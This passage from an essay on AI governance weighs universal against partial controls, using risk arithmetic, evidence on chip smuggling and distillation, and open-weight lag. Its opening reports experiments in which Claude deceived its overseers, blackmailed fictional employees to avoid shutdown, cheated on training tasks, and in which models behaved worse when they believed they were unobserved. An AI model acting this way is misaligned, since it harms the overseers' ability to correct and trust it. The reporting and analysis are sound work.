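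Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce power-seeking systems. He thinks it rests on hidden assumptions, and he is fairly optimistic about shaping a model's character and inspecting its internal workings. If he is right, a careful company is safer than a careless one. But he adds that the worst companies "can still be a danger to everyone" however good the best ones are.

One reply is that Anthropic's own systems carry this danger, and Amodei himself supplies much of the evidence. In one laboratory experiment, researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's model, training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined the employees who gave it instructions. In another, researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Models from the other major developers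 often did the same.

Critics call such experiments artificial and say they entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and one of his examples came from real training environments. Researchers told Claude not to cheat on its tasks but left cheating possible. Claude cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem in a way hardly anyone would have predicted, by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it helped researchers understand the environments.

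Amodei's essay also gives reasons to doubt the safety tests that Anthropic relies on against this danger. A model that behaves well only when it is being tested would pass them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of its pre-release evaluations, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state so that it believed it was not being evaluated.

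Some people inside the companies have drawn stronger conclusions. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Both are personal judgements, but Pachocki's conflicts with his employer's commercial interest.

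Amodei's position has also changed. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped. By September, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the pace a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

On 6 December, Anthropic's CEO still opposed a pause by the United States alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" and added, "but we should try". He thought such a pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. Anthropic had just announced some steps to slow its own development, including a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors.

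On loss of control, Amodei now accepts that a pause binding everyone, including his own company, would be worth having. He still disagrees with supporters of a universal control, but largely about whether anyone could get China to join and comply.

### Domination by one government

Anthropic defends restricting only some governments mainly by arguing that the danger of domination depends on who builds the AI. To address that danger, a rule that keeps chips out of China does not need to cover everyone. Extending it to American companies could even defeat its purpose by letting China take the lead. Amodei fears that such a lead would keep growing, because each generation of AI can help to design the next.

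His own ranking complicates this defence because it includes democracies and AI companies, which a chip rule aimed at Beijing does not restrain. He proposes limits on how democracies use AI, above all a refusal to allow mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and close public scrutiny of AI companies. These measures would leave the companies free to build the systems, and would rely on a government to obey the rules while it held a tool that could help it break them.

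A universal halt would also prevent domination if it held, because no government would have the system. But if a treaty stopped everyone except one secret military project, the country that cheated would have no rival, and the risk of domination might be higher than with no treaty. The risk of losing control would still fall, since the world would face one risky project instead of several. Anyone who mainly fears domination should therefore demand much better verification before agreeing to a universal control.

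The two dangers are also connected. Amodei argues that denying China chips for a few years would give democracies a lead they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. A control on one government would then also reduce the danger of losing control of AI, if American companies used the time to be more careful instead of racing one another.

### Additive, weakest-link and best-shot problems

If any builder could cause the disaster, the value of a partial control depends on how the separate risks combine. Economists have studied a similar question about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. They had traditionally assumed that the total amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) examined two other possibilities, a weakest-link case in which the smallest contribution sets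 the total and a best-shot case in which the largest does.

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied a similar distinction to relations between countries, and Anomaly (2009) reviewed his examples. Slowing climate change is roughly additive. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little greenhouse gas to make much difference, so the effort can succeed without them. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, since one country with a good enough missile system would protect everyone.

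Advanced AI has elements of all three. Ordinary harms such as fraud add up across the people who commit them. If one uncontrollable system would be a catastrophe for the whole world, preventing it looks more like eradicating polio. Defence can be a best-shot problem, because one laboratory might discover a reliable way to control powerful systems and publish it for everyone. A universal halt could stop that laboratory along with the dangerous ones.

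Hirshleifer also argued that people left to themselves tend to provide too little of a public good, but that the shortfall is considerably smaller in weakest-link cases and larger in best-shot ones. He used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

Yudkowsky and Soares similarly predict in their supplement that leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them too would sincerely keep to a treaty. But they concede that some country might be reckless enough to go ahead if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but a leader who believed them would still act on them, so the prediction depends on persuading governments of the danger.

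### Five developers

Suppose that five developers are building systems that could escape control, and that each has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. (The numbers are invented.) A developer under an effective control has no chance of causing one. The world escapes only if every unbound developer avoids a catastrophe. With n unbound developers and a chance p for each, the total risk is

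1 − (1 − p)^n.

With all five developers unbound, the risk is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67.2 percent. The table gives the risk as a control binds more of them, and repeats the calculation for much safer and much more dangerous developers.

| Developers bound | Total risk at 1% each | Total risk at 20% each | Total risk at 90% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 67.2% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 59.0% | 99.99% |
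| 2 | 3.0% | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 36.0% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If five developers each have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, binding the first lowers the total risk by about 8 percentage points, and binding the last lowers it by 20. Whichever developer is bound first, the reduction is smaller because the other four together are still more likely than not to cause a catastrophe.

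If each of the five developers poses a 90 percent risk, a control that binds only four of them still leaves a 90 percent risk, so almost all of the benefit depends on binding everyone. If each poses a 1 percent risk, the total is close to the sum of the individual risks, and binding any one developer lowers it by about one percentage point.

A rough test is to add up each developer's chance of causing the harm. If the sum is far below one, as with five developers at 1 percent each, a control that binds only some developers removes close to their share of the risk. If the sum is well above one, most of the benefit comes from binding the last few developers.

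The people most alarmed about AI therefore get the least from a partial control and have the most reason to insist on a complete one. Someone who puts the danger at 1 percent per developer can welcome each new participant, but binding the fifth developer does as much good as binding the first. That person's only reason to stop at four of the five would be that the fifth is harder to bind, as a determined holdout probably would be.

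If two of the five developers were Chinese and chip controls stopped both completely, the same arithmetic would put the overall risk of loss of control at 48.8 percent, down from 67.2 percent, assuming a 20 percent risk for each developer. All of the remaining risk would come from the three developers outside China.

Real developers are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose instead that four careful ones have a 5 percent chance each and a careless one has a 60 percent chance. The combined chance is 67.4 percent, almost the same as before. A voluntary pause by the four careful developers alone would lower it to 60 percent, while a rule that bound only the careless one would lower it to 18.5 percent. Counting the developers who sign up to a control can therefore be misleading, especially if the careful ones are the most willing to sign.

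### The unilateralist's curse

Careful and well-meaning developers can still produce a bad result together. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member takes the step if they independently judge that it would serve the common good, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

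In the model, the step has a true value, and each member sees that value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, each member has some chance p of wrongly thinking it positive. With N members, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same form as the formula for the five developers. Suppose the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. The standard deviation measures how far judgements typically stray. A member acting alone would then go ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about half with four members and 58 percent with five.

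For AI, the step might be training a system that nobody can yet control. If five companies with equally good intentions each judged whether it was safe to proceed, the one that most overestimated how safe it was would go first. On this model, even a company founded to be safer than its rivals adds one more judgement that could be wrong.

The model assumes that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it, which is the same premise about builders. The model therefore suits loss of control much better than domination, where the builder's identity and motives are the problem.

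Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group share what they know, hold a vote, or demand a larger apparent benefit before acting. National laws can help, but the problem returns between countries, because the country that judges the technology most favourably is the most likely to permit it. The curse also works in reverse when a control needs everyone's consent. If a treaty binding all countries takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, one country that wrongly thinks it harmful can block it.

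*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in all agents. Bostrom and colleagues themselves show that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse by allowing for the chance that they are the most optimistic in their group.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back. This is a fair point about whistleblowers and unorthodox scientists, but it is less convincing about AI companies, whose investors and competitors push them to go ahead.

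### Misuse by many attackers

Far more people can misuse an advanced model than can build one. The builder affects the danger of misuse mainly by deciding who may use the model and with what safeguards.

If a control stops 80 of 100 attackers who would each commit a fraud of similar size, it removes 80 percent of the harm, which most governments would consider a great success. But if each attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of causing one decisive catastrophe, such as a pandemic so severe that a second attack would add little harm, the same control reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 99.4 to 64.2 percent.

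If each attacker's chance of success is 0.1 percent, however, the control lowers the risk from 9.5 to 2.0 percent, again removing almost four-fifths of it. A partial control can therefore be well worth having even against catastrophic misuse, as long as attackers rarely succeed. Amodei thinks biological attacks probably wouldn't follow the instant they become widely possible, but he considers the risk serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

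These figures apply if the control stops a typical selection of attackers, but it may instead stop the least determined. If the 80 it stops each have a 1 percent chance of succeeding and the 20 it misses each have a 10 percent chance, the risk that at least one succeeds falls only from 94.6 to 87.8 percent.

### What the independence assumption hides

All of these calculations treat one actor's failure as unrelated to another's. But AI companies use similar training methods, and Amodei warns that these "may fail in a correlated way". In the extreme case, all five developers share a hidden flaw that has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 20 percent, far below the 67.2 percent calculated by assuming independence. But binding only four of the developers would not reduce this risk, because the fifth would still have the flaw. A supporter of universal control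 could therefore accept the lower estimate and still have a stronger case for binding the last developer.

Developers also react to one another. A minor accident at one company might frighten the others into taking more care, in which case the table understates the benefit of partial controls. Pressure to win the customers of companies that had stopped would instead lead the remaining developers to take less care. If binding two of the five developers raised the risk from each of the other three from 20 to 31 percent, the total risk would return to about 67 percent.

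The calculations also give each developer a single chance, without dates, so the table would show no benefit from a control that only delayed some of them. Such a delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make the systems safer, though its value would depend partly on how soon developers not bound by the control caught up.

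## How long a partial control delays those outside it

The argument for binding everyone assumes that developers outside a partial control soon match the capability of those inside it. Most of the evidence comes from China, because the United States has tried since 2022 to keep the most advanced chips from reaching it. Chinese developers can still buy smuggled chips, rent computers abroad, use Chinese chips or train on the outputs of American models. People who cannot build a model can wait for a developer to publish the weights of a capable one.

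### Smuggled chips

Researchers usually count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2023 and which American rules keep from China. The research group Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimated that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, the low end about a fifth, and the high end more than half.

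Epoch AI blended two estimates to get this figure. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI lowered that number to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and arrived at about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, which gave about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

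Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper, had already estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips would then have made up about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates agree fairly well, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because ChinaTalk's analyst started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI borrowed their method of counting dealers.

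Court cases and customs records are firmer evidence that the trade is large. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said it would be the largest export-control case in American history. Prosecutors explicitly state in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, although they appear to believe that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons, but seldom by a factor of six.

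The price of smuggled chips is also some evidence of how much the rule hinders developers. Grunewald and Fist found reports that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI lists both the manufacturer's price and the resale price for two deals, with markups of about 28 percent and just over 100 percent. A developer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money, which slows the developer down but does not cut off the supply.

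The amount of smuggling also depends on enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the rules, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. Grunewald and Fist calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the bureau's annual enforcement budget. They concluded that the government should strengthen enforcement with more staff and with software that lets a chip's owner prove where it is. Evasion reached this scale under a poorly funded control, and a better funded one might do considerably better.

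### Computers rented abroad

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies use outside China. American rules generally let a Chinese company rent time on chips in a Malaysian or American data centre unless it is on a sanctions list or intends a forbidden use. Feith calls this a gap that officials have acknowledged for years without closing. The Biden administration issued a restriction in its last days, but the Trump administration withdrew it.

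Estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent are very imprecise. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper limit of about 9 million H100-equivalents, which is all the compute available for commercial rent worldwide, out of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Its lower limit counts only the deals that journalists have confirmed. The true figure must be far below 9 million, since American, European and other customers share the same supply. But if Chinese companies rented even a tenth of that supply, they would have 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs customer identity checks like those banks make, both to enforce its existing rules and to learn how people get around them.

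Until the end of May 2026, Chinese firms also had a way to own the chips abroad. Feith says their overseas subsidiaries had apparently been buying servers with Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips for months. The administration had stopped enforcing one rule a year earlier without formally replacing it. On 31 May the bureau announced that such sales needed a licence.

### Chinese chips and the shortage

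China's own chips have so far been much weaker than the other substitutes. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. The B300 is newer and faster than the H100. The institute put American production at about 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be roughly 1 to 2 percent of that. Feith also cites McGuire, who writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

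Some of Huawei's supply also came from outside China. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make 2 million components for its AI processors. Huawei's next model uses two per processor, so that would be enough for a million processors. TSMC stopped production for the shell companies when it discovered the deception.

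Chinese developers have mostly trained on foreign chips. Grunewald and Fist report that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two used Chinese chips for training. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, this is because controls on chipmaking machines make it expensive for China to produce enough chips, and because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Supporters of export controls can cite the two-in-22 figure as proof that China still depends on foreign suppliers, but Chinese developers obtained enough foreign chips, some of them legally, to train the other 20 models. China had imported about $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules, before Washington restricted it in April 2025.

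Chinese companies are almost certainly short of computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their plans. Even Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which expects the controls largely to fail in their aim, accepts that they appear to limit Chinese firms' computing power.

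The Chinese government has also contributed to the shortage. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted their import. The US administration then approved the stronger H200 in December 2025, but as of April 2026 China had received none. Feith thinks Chinese resistance may be as much a cause as American licensing, since some officials in Beijing may want to make Chinese laboratories use Huawei's chips.

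CSIS expects the controls to lose their effect. It grants that they briefly set China back, but calls them "at best a short-term palliative" because they pushed China into an all-out effort to make its own chips. Feith answers that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions to provoke it. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created the effort, but it doesn't establish how many years the effort will take, and neither side has a firm figure.

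### Distillation

Training on another model's outputs doesn't require smuggled chips, and it saves computing because the developer can copy some results of expensive training without repeating it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China select committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This contribution is much harder to estimate than the number of smuggled chips, because an American company can count suspicious accounts and their requests but cannot know how good the Chinese model would have been without the American model's outputs.

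Events in the autumn of 2026 provided a crude test of how long a partial control delays those outside it. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, OpenAI published its first report on its own countermeasures, and three American security agencies issued a joint advisory. For over two months after Kimi K3, Chinese companies released only lighter, cheaper models, which sceptics took as a sign that they had depended on distillation. Then, on 24 October Beijing time, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored close to the best American systems. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) called it the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models all come from distillation, and repeated Moonshot's explanation that K3's gains came from its own architecture.

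Neither inference is strong. Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences tightened and used them in the October model. Two months without a flagship release is too short a time to show that Chinese developers were stuck.

The Chinese models' weaknesses may be a better clue. British and American government testers jointly evaluated Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it fell well short of the leading American models, which averaged 76.2 percent. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason, which is plausible because distillation passes on only what appears in the collected answers, and American companies block many answers about cyberattacks. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less effort into this skill.

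If Chinese developers rely on distillation, they can stay close behind the leaders but cannot overtake them. A pause by the American laboratories would then slow the Chinese developers too, because they would have no better model to copy.

### Published weights

For people who only want to use a model, the delay ends when somebody publishes a good enough one. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than two weeks after first offering the model on its own servers. Once weights are public, copies and variants spread quickly. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

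The largest models need expensive hardware, so anyone with an ordinary computer has to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best systems within a year. An attacker who rented a server would wait only until an open-weight developer caught up.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The delay is now about three months on general tests. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored each major open-weight model on an index of AI progress and looked for the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Earlier flagship models had similar gaps on release,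 including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other general estimates range from about 2 to 10 months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used a related index and found that the gap peaked near 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of 4 months in the first part of 2026. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the House China committee, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models, both open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023.

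Estimates of the gap vary partly because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. A developer can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about flat-pack furniture.

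Even indexes from the same testing company can rank models differently. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, used the company's main index, on which Kimi was two points ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Comparisons over several years are harder because the tests that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 are now too easy. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* therefore divides the history into eras and judges the early models by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

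All of these figures compare public models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American laboratories hold back stronger systems for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the real gap is wider than the published one.

### The gap in cyberattack skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, based on two kinds of test. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusted the network result less because it had only a few such networks. In 2025, it had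 measured gaps of six to ten months.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. A month later, the House committees wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds", particularly in cybersecurity. Their evidence appears to be an Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The report found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had done five months earlier.

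A five-month lead in one striking ability is compatible with an average lead of six or seven months across many tests. The committees were right that six months is no longer a safe assumption, but their evidence does not indicate that the lead has collapsed. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and wants tighter chip controls, also has an interest in the more alarming interpretation.

The latest British results suggest that the gap has stopped closing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that Moonshot's model did about as well as Anthropic's June 2026 model on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap of four to seven months had "broadly held". But the models that anyone can now download are far more capable than those of a year ago. CNAS therefore argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do and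 not only by how far behind they are.

### What the lag owes to export rules

Open-weight models trail closed ones partly because the companies with the best models prefer to sell access to them, so a three-month lag does not measure the delay caused by export controls. In Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the leading closed model's earlier scores, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy any chip it likes, so export rules did not cause its lag.

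Measuring the delay caused by the chip rules would require knowing when the same Chinese developers would have reached the same capability with free access to chips, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers could compare Chinese developers with European ones, who can buy the chips, to see whether the Chinese developers lost ground after the controls began in October 2022. They could also estimate how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and how much sooner they could have trained each model with them. Either study would have to account for differences in money, talent and state support, and for distillation, which may hide a delay that the rules caused.

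The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. By a rough calculation, if China's total grew at that pace, it would reach America's present level in a little over two years. China's best models are only months behind, so its developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways. Chatham House credits better algorithms, pointing to DeepSeek's efficient use of memory and its training on artificial data. Distillation and rented computers probably help too, and much of America's computing power serves customers instead of training new models.

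The missing comparison matters less for judging a unilateral pause, which depends on how soon the others would catch up, whatever has held them back so far. If every American laboratory stopped, the published lags suggest that Chinese developers would match today's public models within months, or perhaps in a year if they lost a source of outputs to copy and the private tests are the better guide. So the catch-up premise looks sound for a voluntary American pause. For chip rules, the evidence shows a real shortage and a great deal of evasion, but not how many months of delay the shortage causes.

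### What a delay is worth

Defenders of partial controls can accept that evasion is certain and still want the delay, because other people may use the time to prepare. Suppose that researchers are looking for a reliable way to control powerful AI. Each month they have the same chance of success, however long they have already worked, and the average time to success is T years. The chance that they succeed within an extra t years is

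1 − e^(−t/T),

where e is about 2.718. The table gives the result for several delays and several degrees of difficulty.

| Extra time | If success takes 1 year on average | If it takes 5 years | If it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 year | 63% | 18% | 5% |
| 3 years | 95% | 45% | 14% |

If a problem takes five years to solve on average and is still unsolved when the extra time starts, a six-month delay gives researchers about a 10 percent chance of solving it in that time, and a three-year delay about 45 percent. If the danger would have arrived in two years without the delay, they already had a 33 percent chance of being ready, and another six months raises it to 39 percent.

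If being ready would prevent $1 trillion of damage (an invented figure), raising the chance of being ready by six percentage points is worth about $60 billion. A control with that effect could easily justify its cost, even if everyone eventually evades it.

The first months of a delay are the most valuable in this model. The first six months add almost 10 percentage points, while the last six months of a three-year delay add fewer than 6. That favours modest partial controls over a long and expensive universal one.

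The result changes if the work must be done in stages. Suppose researchers must solve two problems in order, each taking two and a half years on average. The average total is still five years, but a six-month delay gives them less than a 2 percent chance of finishing both, and a three-year delay gives them about a 34 percent chance. Short delays are then nearly useless, and someone who believes the control problem must be solved in stages has good reason to prefer a long halt that binds everyone.

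In cybersecurity, by contrast, a delay of a few months can be useful without any breakthrough, because partial progress counts. A defender who repairs half the serious flaws in a country's software removes a good part of the danger. AISI therefore describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

### Whether anyone uses the time

The calculation depends on people working on the problem during the delay. If they doubled their pace for those six months, the chance of solving a five-year problem would rise from 10 to 18 percent, and if they did nothing, it would be zero. CSIS likewise argues that chip controls can't secure America's position unless the government also invests heavily in domestic research and manufacturing.

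Defenders used the most recent head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, before comparable models were openly available. The head start came from Anthropic's decision to limit the release and from the time Zhipu needed to catch up. It is unknown how much of that time was due to chip rules.

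Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the repair. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the published repairs for flaws in Firefox before the updates had gone out. The model worked out how to attack six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Defenders who publish a repair but deliver it slowly may therefore help an attacker who has the same model.

By late October, people in the industry were calling the surge in newly disclosed flaws "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thought the reported strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", since more people were finding and repairing flaws. He also expected disclosures to keep rising for a long time. Open-weight models keep improving, so defenders may still be repairing the flaws that one model can exploit when the next is released.

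## Whether restraint by some moves development to the less careful

Restricting some AI developers can increase activity among those the control doesn't bind, an effect called displacement or leakage. If one company stops training new models, for example, its customers and some of its engineers may move to a rival that continues. The argument for binding everyone includes the premise that displaced AI work goes to less careful developers. If enough of it does, a partial control is worse than no control.

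### When displacement outweighs the benefit

Suppose a control cuts risky activity among the developers it binds by an amount A, and a fraction L of that activity reappears elsewhere. Each unit of activity carries a risk r inside the control and R outside it. The control removes A × r of risk and adds L × A × R, so its net benefit is

A(r − L·R).

If actors outside the control are as careful as those it binds, the control helps unless all of the restricted activity reappears outside it. If they are three times as risky, the control does harm once more than a third of the activity reappears.

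Displacement is easy to confuse with catching up. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would match today's best American model next March whatever American companies did. That would not count towards L, even if every American laboratory had stopped by then. If the laboratory got there in January instead, because it had won the American companies' customers and spent the revenue on computing, the difference would count towards L.

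The blogger Decker (2026) predicts in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks, but he does not estimate how much of this the pause itself would cause. He also worries that a company that lost its lead during a pause would be less careful when it started again. Safety measures such as closer monitoring during training take time and money, and he thinks a company can spare these only if it has a lead and some market power.

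L can also be negative. Rivals that train on a leading company's outputs have less to copy when that company stops, and rivals that were hurrying to keep up with it may slow down. Some may decide to stop too. The control then does good beyond its effect on the companies it binds.

### Leakage in climate policy

Economists have spent years estimating the leakage rate, L, for carbon dioxide. If one country taxes emissions, its steel and cement makers may lose business to factories in countries without the tax. L is the resulting rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home.

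Most estimates come from simulations of world trade. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 25 such studies and found leakage rates of 5 to 25 percent, averaging 14 percent. When the simulated countries also taxed the carbon in their imports, the average fell to 6 percent.

Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner, in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), compared French manufacturers inside the European Union's carbon market with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16 percent, and the researchers found no evidence that they had moved the work to unregulated firms or markets. In Europe's carbon market, at least, displacement seems to have been smaller than feared.

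A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so in climate policy R equals r and 14 percent leakage leaves 86 percent of the benefit. The table applies the same leakage rates to cases in which outsiders are riskier and shows the remaining benefit as a share of what the control would achieve without displacement.

| Outsiders' risk compared with insiders' | L at which the control starts to do harm | Benefit left if L is 14% | Benefit left if L is 25% |
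|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 86% | 75% |
| 2 times | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| 3 times | 33% | 58% | 25% |
| 10 times | 10% | −40% | −150% |

A credible leakage rate for AI would be very hard to produce. Climate economists can compare thousands of factories under dozens of policies, and they agree on what to count. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, and none has stopped training long enough for anyone to see what its rivals did. There is also no agreed unit of risky AI development. Computing power is the obvious candidate, but a company can use the same chips to train a dangerous model, test it or answer customers' questions.

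The closest thing to an experiment was the 19 days in June when a Commerce Department directive kept two of Anthropic's models offline. Rivals' sales records could show where the customers went. They would be weaker evidence of where development would go, because a customer can switch models in an afternoon, while moving a research programme takes much longer.

R is at least as hard to estimate as L, especially for China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in the best model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If he is right, R is closer to r than Amodei assumes, and a control could tolerate more displacement.

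### A race between equally willing gamblers

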